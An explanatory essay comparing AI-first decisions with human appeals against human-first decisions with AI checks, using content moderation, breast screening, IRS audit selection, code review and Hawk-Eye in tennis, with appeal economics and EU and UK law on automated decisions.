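# Whether AI should make first decisions or review human ones

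## How review hierarchies work and where AI can sit in them

In a review hierarchy, one person or machine decides a case, and another then checks the decision, hears a complaint about it or settles a disagreement over it. Courts, social media platforms, tax authorities, cancer screening programmes and software teams all work this way. People used to do nearly every step. AI systems can now do several of them, so an institution that wants to use AI has to choose which step to hand over first.

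Suppose a user writes an angry comment about a politician, and the platform removes it as a threat. In one arrangement, a machine removes the comment, and a person looks at it only if the user complains. In the other, a moderator removes it, and a machine then checks the removal and flags it if it looks wrong. Both arrangements use a human, a machine and the same rulebook, but the human sees only disputed cases in the first and every case that comes up for decision in the second, where the machine influences which decisions get another look.

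### The tiers

The first pass is the first decision on a case, before any review. It starts when a case arrives, such as when someone reports a post or a clinic takes a mammogram. Every error that a later tier might correct is already present when the first pass ends.

An appeal is a review that happens only when an affected person asks for it, so it can reach only errors that someone knows about and thinks worth contesting. A user whose comment the platform removed may well appeal. If the platform leaves up a real threat, the person who posted it has no reason to complain, and the mistake reaches the appeal tier only if the target or whoever reported the post also has a right to challenge the decision.

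Appeals also have rules about who gets a hearing and how closely the reviewer examines the decision. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) uses the US federal courts as a model for appeals against AI decisions. Those courts review some questions "de novo", meaning the appeal judges decide afresh, and others only for "clear error", meaning they largely defer to the trial court. The loser of a trial can take the case to a three-judge circuit court, whereas the Supreme Court mostly picks the cases it hears. An institution designing its own appeals faces similar choices and can also charge a fee or offer free help to people who appeal, and each of these choices affects which errors reach the reviewer.

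In universal review, a standing rule requires the institution to take a second look at every case, whether or not anyone complains. This can catch errors in both directions if it covers decisions to leave something alone as well as decisions to act. A platform that double-checked all its removals but none of the posts it left up would have universal review of removals only.

In a random audit, the institution reviews a random sample of cases. Any error can end up in the sample, but most won't, so the audit corrects few of them. It is mainly useful for measuring how often decisions are wrong. Because cases are selected regardless of who complained or which ones looked suspicious, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole caseload, as long as the auditor can tell a right decision from a wrong one.

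Arbitration is a further decision that settles a disagreement between two earlier readers. If only disagreements go to arbitration, it can't correct an error that both readers made. Some breast screening centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers agree to recall a woman for further tests. Arbitrators at those centres can stop a needless recall, but they still never see a cancer that both readers overlooked.

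### Errors and rates

A wrongful action, or false positive, occurs when an institution removes a post, calls a woman back after cancer screening or audits a taxpayer without good cause. A missed case, or false negative, is a violation, cancer, tax evasion or bug that the institution fails to catch. Suppose a platform decides on 1,000 posts, 100 of which break its rules, with the following result.

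| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 880 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a reader rightly clears, here 880 out of 900, or about 98%. Even with specificity that high, one removal in five was wrongful, because harmless posts outnumber bad ones nine to one and a small error rate among them produces many wrongful removals.

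If people whose posts were removed can appeal, and 10 of the 100 do, the appeal rate (the share of appealable decisions that people appeal) is 10%. If the reviewer reverses 6 of those 10 removals, the overturn rate (the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses) is 60%. Even if all 6 reversals are correct, 14 wrongful removals and all 20 missed cases remain.

Neither rate gives the error rate of the first pass. Someone who saw only the 60% might conclude that most removals were mistakes, when only 20% were. Counting successful appeals as a share of all removals gives 6%, which is too low. A random audit of 100 of the 1,000 posts would find four errors on average, two of each kind, which matches the true error rate of 4% across all the posts.

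### Four hierarchies

In content moderation before AI, users reported posts, paid moderators made the first pass, and other moderators heard complaints. Automated systems now share the first pass. In Europe, the law partly determines who reviews those first decisions. The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union in 2022, requires online platforms other than small firms to offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision. People whose reports the platform rejected can use it too, so some missed cases can be appealed. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which platforms may not make solely by automated means. The Act permits automation in the first pass but requires platforms to disclose it. A user who loses a complaint can go to an independent dispute body or to court. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court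 dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, these bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, but platforms must deal with them in good faith.

European breast screening relies on double reading. Two trained readers examine each mammogram, generally independently, and when they disagree they either reach a consensus through discussion or send the images to a third reader for arbitration. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) describe this as a way to catch more cancers without recalling every woman whose images either reader found suspicious. The second reader therefore reviews every case, but usually without seeing the first reader's answer. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that some UK centres arbitrate only disagreements,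 while others arbitrate every proposed recall.

Before AI, trained people held all of these tiers. Warren and colleagues describe three roles for AI. It can replace one of the two readers, support a reader's decision, or do triage, which means using an AI score to decide how much human attention a case gets, including none. As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines favoured AI as support for two human readers and advised against a single reader with AI support. Both recommendations are conditional, and the guideline group rated the certainty of the supporting evidence as very low.

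In tax, an audit is the action itself, comparable to taking down a post, and the first pass is the choice of which returns to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used a computer to help make that choice long before modern AI. GAO's *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns*, a 1970s summary by the congressional watchdog now named the Government Accountability Office, describes a scoring formula that the IRS derived from a random sample of returns. Human classifiers then read the selected returns, along with attached papers unavailable to the computer, and decided which needed an audit. Usually, someone else carried out the audit. An IRS fact sheet, *The Examination (Audit) Process* (2006), describes the same sequence thirty years later, with the computer scoring returns and staff screening those with the highest scores.

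AI has displaced mainly the classifier. For individual returns, a machine-learning model has replaced manual classification and recommends the three issues on a return that most deserve examination, as the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) reports in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). The examiner and the examiner's manager can add or remove issues. For corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, human classifiers still review what a model flags. After the audit, a taxpayer who disputes the result can go to the examiner's manager, to an appeal within the IRS and to the courts. The IRS appeal covers the proposed change to the tax, not the decision to select the return. The IRS also runs random audits in the sense defined above. Under its National Research Program, it examines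 a random sample of returns and uses the results to update its selection formula, as it explains to taxpayers.

In code review, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The programmer's own judgement that the change is ready is the first pass. Automated tests run, and then one or more colleagues read the change and approve it, ask for revisions or reject it. Many teams require an approval for every merge, which makes the review universal. Before AI, programmers did both the first pass and the review, using test suites and style checkers to help. An author who disagreed with the reviewer could argue the point in the comments or ask a more senior colleague. Because every submitted change has already been judged ready by its author, the first pass can let bugs through, but only the review can wrongly hold up a sound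 change. An AI system can now write the change, review it, or do both.

### Where the four differ

People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may not know that a machine decided about them. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring a platform that restricts a post to give the post's author reasons and disclose any automated means it used. The Act makes exceptions for bulk commercial spam and for users whose contact details the platform lacks. A taxpayer under audit gets a letter, a woman knows when the programme recalls her, and a programmer sees the reviewer's comments.

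Missed cases, by contrast, often go unchallenged. A woman whose cancer both readers overlooked receives a normal result, so she has no reason to contest it. A tax evader whom the IRS passed over has no reason to object, and the other taxpayers who bear the cost never learn of the error. The future users of a program do not read its pull requests, so they cannot object when a reviewer misses a bug.

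The four fields also differ in whether anyone finds out if a decision was correct. This is most likely in breast screening, though it can take years. Further tests show whether a recall was justified, and some cancers that screening did not find appear later as interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. For these cases, NHS guidance for England, *Breast screening*, last updated in November 2024, requires at least two reviewers to independently re-examine the earlier images. If they agree that the cancer was obvious, the service must follow the duty of candour, a legal duty to be open with the patient. But an interval cancer is not necessarily a reader's mistake. According to the guidance, roughly 3 in every 1,000 women screened have an interval cancer, and in about 80% of these cases the earlier mammogram shows no visible cancer.

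A tax audit that ends in "no change" because the taxpayer substantiated every item under review shows that the selection was unproductive. The agency learns about the returns it didn't audit mainly from its random sample. Examiners overlook things even there, so the IRS adjusts its estimates of unpaid tax upward, as GAO notes in its work on the tax gap. Software bugs may come to light when the program fails, or may go unnoticed for years. Content moderation has no equivalent of a biopsy or a crash to show whether a decision was right. Whether an angry comment was a threat is a judgement under the platform's rules, and a reversal on appeal shows only that a second reviewer disagreed with the first.

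Last, some wrong decisions are easier to undo than others. A platform can restore a removed comment, but the discussion may have ended by then. Further tests can clear a woman after a needless recall, but they cannot undo the anxiety of waiting, and a cancer that screening missed may keep growing until it causes symptoms or the next appointment is due. A taxpayer cannot recover the time spent on a needless audit, even by appealing. The IRS generally has only three years from the filing or due date, whichever is later, to assess more tax, so it may find an underpayment too late to act, although that limit does not protect deliberate fraud. Programmers can usually reverse a merged change in minutes, unless the bug has already leaked or destroyed data. Timing therefore matters as much as who does the reviewing. The EDPS regards oversight during live operation as potentially the most consequential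 kind, since a person can then step in before the output takes effect. Code review and double reading also happen before a decision takes effect, while an appeal against a removal happens afterward.

### Three views of where AI belongs

One view is that AI should make the first decision and people should hear the appeals. Cohen and colleagues call this design "human-on-appeal" and contrast it with having a person validate every output. A second view is that people should make the first decisions and AI should check each one, including those nobody would complain about. A third is that cases should be divided by difficulty, so that AI settles the clear ones and people spend their time on the doubtful ones.

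## The case for AI deciding first and humans hearing appeals

Cohen and colleagues assume that most hospitals adopting AI will want a person involved somewhere, and argue that this person often does more good hearing appeals than confirming every output. Most of their examples come from medicine, but they intend the argument to also cover lenders, schools and companies whose systems make decisions about people.

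### What a person adds on appeal

The most obvious benefit is that people spend less time reviewing. On the platform described earlier, a person would read 10 posts instead of 1,000. An institution with few specialists can keep them for disputed cases. But saving time would equally justify having no human review at all, so the argument depends on people being more useful at the appeal than at the first pass.

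Human reviewers might improve on an AI's first decision, because an appeal can bring in facts that the model lacked. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to feature in the formula, yet anyone who hears about this one knows to ignore the prediction. Cohen and colleagues give a medical example. A system that ranks patients for a kidney may sensibly count the distance between donor and recipient. But patients in Hawaii face exceptional travel and waiting times because it is so far from the mainland, and a human reviewer might decide that this justifies a different outcome.

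The Hawaii case differs slightly from the broken-leg case because every patient in Hawaii has the same problem. After one appeal succeeds, it makes sense to change the formula so that the next patient does not have to appeal. Cohen and his co-authors also expect appeals to show developers which variables a model is missing.

People can also make first decisions worse. The psychological research that Cohen and colleagues cite found human judges less reliable than algorithms, prone to error in unfamiliar settings and susceptible to biased information about the person in front of them. The people who hear appeals will be equally fallible, so the case for human appeals has to rest on appealed cases being unusual. In these cases, someone has pointed to a fact or a principle that the model may have missed, which the reviewer can examine. If an appellant has nothing to add and just wants a different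 answer, a human who decides the case afresh may well do worse than the model.

Some disputes are more about fairness than accuracy, and Cohen and colleagues would leave these to people so that institutions need not try to "automate morality". They also think appeals give affected people a voice. In fertility treatment, for example, software can rank embryos from microscope images. A young couple with money may accept the ranking because they can try another cycle, but an older woman with few eggs left may badly want an embryologist to reconsider it, since the ranking could mean she never has a child.

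They see appeals as especially valuable where people compete for something scarce, such as organs, ventilators or hospital beds. But giving a kidney to a successful appellant denies it to the patient who was next in line, who may never learn that there was an appeal. Courts let the opposing party answer, and an appeal process for scarce goods needs some equivalent, or it will favour those who appeal.

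Research in social psychology suggests that people regard a procedure as fairer when they can appeal, but a process can feel fair while leaving most errors in place. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence comparing different ways of combining humans and AI, and they offered their proposal partly to encourage such research. They argue by analogy with courts and draw on findings about human judgement in general.

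### When the right people appeal

Appeals save more time if people whom the first decision wronged are more likely than others to appeal. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, built an economic theory of courts on this point. Litigants often know something about whether the court made a mistake, so if the loser can start an appeal, the higher court hears only a subset of cases, in which errors are more common. This can cost less than making every trial more careful. In this theory, the loser starts the process because the higher court could not pick out the doubtful cases without first examining them.

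The platform example shows how much this can matter. Of its 100 removals, 20 were wrongful, and the reviewer reversed 6 of the 10 that users appealed. If the reviewer was right each time, 6 of the 20 wronged users appealed (30%), compared with 4 of the other 80 (5%), and the reviewer found six errors by reading ten posts. Checking removals at random would take 30 posts on average to find as many. If both groups had appealed at the same rate, the appeals would have been no better than a random sample for finding errors.

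Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) states the condition under which the sorting is perfect. Let *W* be what a wronged person can expect to gain from appealing, *N* what a rightly treated person can expect to gain, and *c* the cost of appealing. Only wronged people appeal if *W* > *c* > *N*. Suppose a reversal is worth $100 to the appellant, and the reviewer reverses 80% of wrong decisions and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Then *W* is $80 and *N* is $10, so the sorting is perfect if an appeal costs more than $10 and less than $80.

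| Cost of appealing | Who appeals | What would restore the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Everyone who lost | A $20 fee, raising the cost to $25 |
| $30 | Only wronged people | Nothing needed |
| $120 | Nobody | A $70 subsidy, lowering the cost to $50 |

The condition fails if the reviewer cannot tell right decisions from wrong ones, because *W* and *N* are then equal and no fee or subsidy can separate the two groups. It also fails if people cannot tell whether the decision wronged them. Someone sued over a debt knows whether she paid it, but an applicant whom a model turned down may not know which fact counted against him.

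A single cost of appealing also won't suit everyone when their stakes differ widely. The cost must be more than 10% of the highest stake to deter all appeals against correct decisions, and less than 80% of the lowest stake to avoid deterring appeals against wrong ones. Both are possible only if the highest stake is less than eight times the lowest. Someone who earns a living from a social media account has far more than eight times as much at stake as someone with twelve followers. Whatever the cost, either the first person will appeal a correct decision or the second won't appeal a wrong one.

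Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), argued that judges' behavior could undermine the theory. If only wronged people appeal, a judge who knows this can reverse every decision without reviewing the case. Everyone who lost then has reason to appeal, so appeals no longer separate the wronged from the rest. Shavell had proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to draw this inference, but Schwartz objected that a rational judge would draw it anyway. Shavell replied that the teachers of civil procedure he had asked thought it unseemly, and perhaps reversible error, for a judge to cite the bringing of an appeal as a reason for a ruling.

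Real courts are some way from the situation that worried Schwartz. According to Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, so an appeal is weak evidence of a mistake. This also means that appeals are far from perfect at separating wronged people from others. The more modest claim remains that appeals are useful when wronged people are noticeably more likely to bring them. Each institution would have to measure whether that is true of its own users.

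A second economic argument for appeals applies less easily to AI. Shavell (2006) argued in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of review improves first decisions, because adjudicators who expect an appeal decide in a way that will prevent it. This works even if few appeals take place. An AI model in use has no career to protect, and the company that runs it has something to lose only if reversals hurt its finances or reputation.

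### Designing the appeal

Courts vary in how much they defer to the decisions they review, and Cohen and colleagues suggest basing the degree of deference on what people and machines are each good at. The AI may be better at judging whether a spot on an X-ray needs a closer look, so the reviewer should overturn its decision only for clear error. If the complaint is that the model is unfair or measures the wrong thing, people should consider the issue afresh and examine the whole model as well as the one output.

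Their example of the second kind is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the data had cost less to treat at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them. A reviewer could not see this pattern in a single patient's file, but may see it when comparing enough cases. Cohen and colleagues therefore want institutions to group similar appeals, much as US courts combine the claims of many customers overcharged by the same company.

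Grouping appeals still depends on people filing them. A patient who receives slightly less help than she needs may not suspect that an algorithm is responsible, let alone that it treats others the same way. Researchers (Obermeyer and colleagues), rather than patients, exposed the bias, and Cohen and colleagues admit that this type of error is not easy to detect.

Appeals would also let reviewers specialise. US patent appeals go to one court, whose judges tend to know more science than most judges. A central team could likewise hear all the appeals about one model, learn its weaknesses and build up precedents for developers to follow. If many hospitals use the same model, an outside body could hear appeals from all of them, much like an accounting auditor. That raises questions about patient data sharing and legal liability. As a compromise, each hospital could hear its own appeals using a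 shared template and report what they reveal.

The hardest choice is how easy appealing should be. If every decision automatically gets a human review, much of the saving disappears. To limit appeals, Cohen and colleagues suggest making the loser pay or penalising frivolous appeals, besides charging fees and hearing only some cases. To encourage appeals, they suggest free "appeal assistants" modelled on public defenders, and a cash reward for appellants who win. The right choice depends on whether the people affected can judge the merits of their own cases.

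Shavell works out when it is worthwhile to have a preliminary look, in which the reviewer decides only whether to hear the case. In his example, a full appeal costs everyone a total of $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary look separates cases with a 10% chance of reversal from cases with a 90% chance. A case whose initial chance is below about 23% should then end without any review, and one between about 23% and 69% should get the preliminary look. Above that, the case should go straight to a full appeal, because the preliminary look would probably only add to the cost. At the outset only the appellant has any idea of the chances, so Shavell would let appellants at the first level of appeal choose between the two routes. A platform's appeals cost far less than a court's, but the thresholds depend only on the ratios between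 the amounts.

People left to themselves will not file the right number of appeals. As Shavell points out, they do not pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they appeal too often. But they also ignore benefits to others, which makes them less likely to appeal. Someone whose appeal exposes a flaw in a model helps everyone whose case the model decides afterwards, but gains only the correction of one decision. This reasoning can support a fee for routine complaints and a subsidy for those that may reveal a general fault, though nobody may know which kind a complaint is when it is filed.

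### What the law requires

European law already comes close to this arrangement for online platforms. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but does not require this for first decisions. The staff need not decide each complaint themselves, however, so software could do much of the work on appeals as well.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies more widely and is less favourable to automation by default. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, based on their explicit consent, or authorised by national or EU law. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* that when the exception is contract or consent,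 the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Guidance suggests an internal review but does not specify how to run one.

A lender in the EU can therefore have a person genuinely take part in the first decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply. The law also allows, but does not recommend, letting a machine decide under an exception to Article 22 and providing a human to anyone who objects.

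The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the right with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate, and would have allowed a contract to justify automation even where a person could have made the decision. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention "reduced to a formal rather than meaningful safeguard" (EDRi, 2026). The member states were also wary. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restored the wording of a right and kept the guarantees that people can obtain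 human intervention and contest the decision.

The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that none of the package was law at that point, because the European Parliament still had to agree its own version and then negotiate with the Council.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that let organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they inform the person, hear any representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The rules are close to what Cohen and colleagues proposed, but they set only minimum safeguards and do not specify how closely the reviewer must look, who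 should hear the appeal or whether anyone will help the appellant.

### People who never appeal

The main objection is that many wronged people never appeal. In the platform example, the appeals were well targeted and the reviewer made no mistakes, yet 14 of the 20 wrongful removals stood. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. It is unknown how many of them had a good case, but neither reason depends on the strength of the case.

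A person may also know how to appeal but lack the information to argue their case. The Houston school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and ended some teachers' contracts partly because of its results. The company behind EVAAS treated its methods as trade secrets. As Lyons and colleagues recount, twelve teachers and their union had to go to court, and they successfully argued that they could not meaningfully challenge the decisions without more information. Most people harmed by an algorithmic decision have no union to sue on their behalf.

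People with more time, money and knowledge of their rights are more likely to appeal, so the errors that remain will tend to affect people who have the least of these. This weakens the argument that appeals help developers improve a model. Developers who rely on successful appeals will fix the faults that hurt people confident enough to complain, but may never hear about the rest, including most missed cases.

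Part of the remedy is to design systems so that people can contest the results. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons and colleagues use Australian administrative law as a guide. Good practice there is to warn someone of a likely adverse decision and let them respond, then give notice of the decision with instructions for seeking review, and supply a statement of reasons on request. The legal scholar Marco Almada, whose work they discuss, would also involve affected people in designing the system, so that fewer decisions need contesting. Some researchers would have software tell a rejected applicant what to change to get a different answer. That helps if the decision was correct on the facts, but someone whose file contains another person's debts needs the record corrected.

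The appeal assistants that Cohen and colleagues propose would help people who find the process confusing or intimidating. They could also improve the sorting by advising against hopeless appeals, but they cannot help someone who does not suspect a mistake.

A cash reward for winning encourages good appeals more than bad ones, whereas a flat subsidy encourages both equally. With the reversal rates used above, a $30 reward for a successful appeal is worth $24 on average to someone who was wronged and only $3 to someone who was treated rightly. A $20 deposit, returned to those who win, has a similar effect because it costs the wronged person $4 on average and the rightly treated person $18. But people without $20 to spare may not appeal, and a reward gives some users a reason to provoke mistakes. Shavell favours fees and outcome-based payments in principle but sees substantial obstacles in practice,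 including how little the authorities know about each case.

Random audits deal with the objection more directly. The platform could review a random half of the 90 removals that nobody appealed. On average it would find seven wrongful ones, so it could estimate that about 14 had gone unchallenged and that appeals had corrected fewer than a third of all wrongful removals. To find violations it had missed, it would also have to sample the posts it left up. Lyons and colleagues likewise think that an audit programme may be better than individual appeals at finding systemic faults such as discrimination.

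An audit can also show where appeals are failing. For example, if the platform finds that its model often misreads one dialect and that people who write in it rarely appeal, it can reconsider every removed post in that dialect without waiting for complaints.

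## The case for humans deciding first and AI checking them

AI can check every human decision, whereas a random audit covers only a sample. The person decides first, without seeing any AI output, and if the AI disagrees, the case gets another look.

### What a machine adds as a checker

Suppose the 20 wrongful removals and 20 missed cases among the platform's 1,000 posts came from a human moderator, and an AI checker queries 75% of wrong decisions and, by mistake, 5% of right ones. It raises 30 justified queries and 48 false alarms, so a second moderator looks at 78 posts. If that moderator gets them all right, the number of errors falls from 40 to 10. The false alarms waste some time, but they don't take down a harmless post or leave up a threat. If the AI had decided first, each of its mistakes would have been a wrong decision from the start.

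An AI checker also covers cases that people missed, which are rarely appealed. German breast screening has used AI as a safety net in this way, and AI code reviewers comment on changes that a programmer already considers ready.

People find this sort of checking hard to sustain. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare, and describes how airports counter this by inserting fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff watch. Software can check hundreds of posts without this decline, but it may misread a dialect the same way every time. It will then miss every moderator's mistake that comes from the same misreading.

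Another argument for humans deciding first is responsibility. A moderator who has read a post and decided to remove it can explain why, whereas someone who approved a machine's removal may have little to explain. But moderators who decide first can still come under pressure to defer to the AI. The EDPS warns that staff may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right. Dismissing an AI's query leaves a record, so a moderator may find it safer to give in.

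The 48 false alarms are harmless only if the second moderator rejects them. If that person always sided with the machine, 48 correct decisions would become wrong and the total would rise to 58 errors, compared with the 40 that the first moderator made alone. Even if the second moderator accepted every justified query, the checker would reduce errors only if the moderator also accepted fewer than 30 of the false alarms. The value of checking therefore depends heavily on how people respond to a machine's answer.

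### People as checkers of machines

Much of the case for humans deciding first rests on evidence that they are poor at checking AI decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven asked for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that all 41 assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors, and that most research contradicts this.

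One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise the case less. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow its advice against the evidence in front of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People also err in the other direction. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. Green argues that people are poor at judging when to follow a machine.

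The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, yet still asks the operator to make sure the machine is doing it well. Explanations of the machine's recommendations don't necessarily help. In an experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and incorrect recommendations did the most harm when they came with limited but easily understood explanations.

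High agreement between people and machines is hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations unless the officers recorded their own judgement before seeing the recommendation.

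Green also criticises the right to human review after an automated decision, because the person already harmed has to request it. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show by experiment that any human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they begin. He does not propose that AI check human decisions instead, and his evidence counts more against human checkers than in favour of AI ones.

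### Judging before the machine answers

If seeing the AI's answer distorts people's judgement, the obvious remedy is to have them commit to a decision before they see it. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that are not urgent. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this remedy in two experiments in which members of the public assessed the guilt of fictional defendants.

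In one experiment, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards innocence or all towards guilt. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a personal judgement. The other group gave a personal judgement before seeing the assessment. When the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were accurate, compared with 37% of those who saw its assessment first.

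The advantage did not last. Most of the people who judged first had given the accurate answer, but only 43% gave it once they saw the AI's wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. In the other group, 34% were accurate at the same step, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Few people adopted the AI's view. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 did so, while 32 became less sure and moved to a "medium" probability of guilt.

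The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases with clearer testimony. The AI was wrong in three of them. When the testimony in those three pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among people who saw the AI's assessment first. When it pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for the others. However, after both groups had seen the AI's answers, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others were right in all three cases.

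People who judge first may also lose the help of correct advice. In the first experiment, 63% of those who saw the AI's answer first were right in both cases where it was correct, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. The second experiment, which used more cases and a finer scale, found no significant difference of this kind.

The participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and trained examiners might be less easily swayed. Still, the results suggest that an institution should not give the original decision-maker the final say after showing them the AI's objection. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first, that AI give a second opinion, and that a separate person or committee settle any disagreement. Their experiments did not include that third party, and an arbitrator who knows that the AI objected may develop the same doubt. Showing the arbitrator both opinions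 without revealing which came from the AI could help prevent this.

### How tennis officials responded to review

An AI checker may also change the first decision, because people know a check is coming. They might take less care because they trust the machine to catch their mistakes, or more care to avoid embarrassment. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues studied this in professional tennis, where it is possible to tell who was right (*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, 2026).

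From 2006, tennis players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call that a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with a reported average error of 3.6 millimetres, then displayed the landing point on a large screen, and the call changed if it was wrong. Officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, which was used to review only the calls that players challenged. Each player had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded.

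Hawk-Eye had already recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure officials' errors with and without review. They used 698 men's singles matches from 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008, 109 from before review and 589 from after. They inferred the officials' original calls from the ball positions, the course of each point and the records of challenges, and tested their matching method against video.

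The mix of errors near the line changed after review was introduced. Before review, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after allowing for differences between shots and matches. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. That fall alone could easily be chance, but the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line is statistically significant when balls up to 40 millimetres inside are included. The difference is smaller and no longer significant when the analysis covers only tournaments that appear both before and after review was introduced, so its size is uncertain.

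The likely reason is that the two mistakes have different consequences for the official. If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the point is over. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision. Officials seem to have avoided this more awkward reversal by calling more close balls in. Within a match, they were also more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, and less likely after it overturned an "in" call.

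Overall, there was no sign that officials had become careless. On balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their rate of initial mistakes was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, their mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points on serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line, while their calls on slower shots probably improved.

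The change in behaviour affects how much review is worth. The table shows unadjusted figures per 100 calls within 100 millimetres of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| Initial mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes corrected on challenge | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Mistakes left standing | 4.10 | 4.92 |

A prospective buyer might forecast the system's benefit by applying its correction rates to the mistakes officials made before it was introduced. That method predicts 3.68 fewer errors per 100 calls. The actual reduction was 4.86, because officials also made fewer mistaken "out" calls before any correction. If both kinds of error do equal harm and corrections have no drawbacks, review is worth 32% more than forecast.

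If a mistaken "in" call does ten times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the forecast saving per 100 calls is equivalent to the harm of 20.73 mistaken "out" calls. The actual saving is only 18.41, because review encouraged the more harmful mistake. The forecast overstates the saving once a mistaken "in" call is about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call.

An institution that tests an AI checker on last year's decisions would make the same forecasting mistake. Suppose a platform's moderators are embarrassed when their removals are reversed but seldom hear about the violations they leave up. Once the checker is introduced, they might start leaving more content up. The platform would see this only if it compared first decisions from before and after the checker was introduced, including decisions that nobody queried.

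Challenges also left most mistakes uncorrected. Of about 12.5 initial mistakes per 100 close calls, players' challenges corrected 3.5 and left nine. Hawk-Eye had tracked all those balls, so the players' choices, not the technology, were limiting its use. The Association of Tennis Professionals, which runs the top men's tour, announced in 2023 that live electronic calls would replace line judges at its events from 2025, citing accuracy and consistency. Where a ball landed is a question of measurement, and an official has no private knowledge that could justify a different answer. Once a machine can measure this immediately for every ball, having a human make the first call mostly adds errors to correct.

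### Baseball chooses challenges

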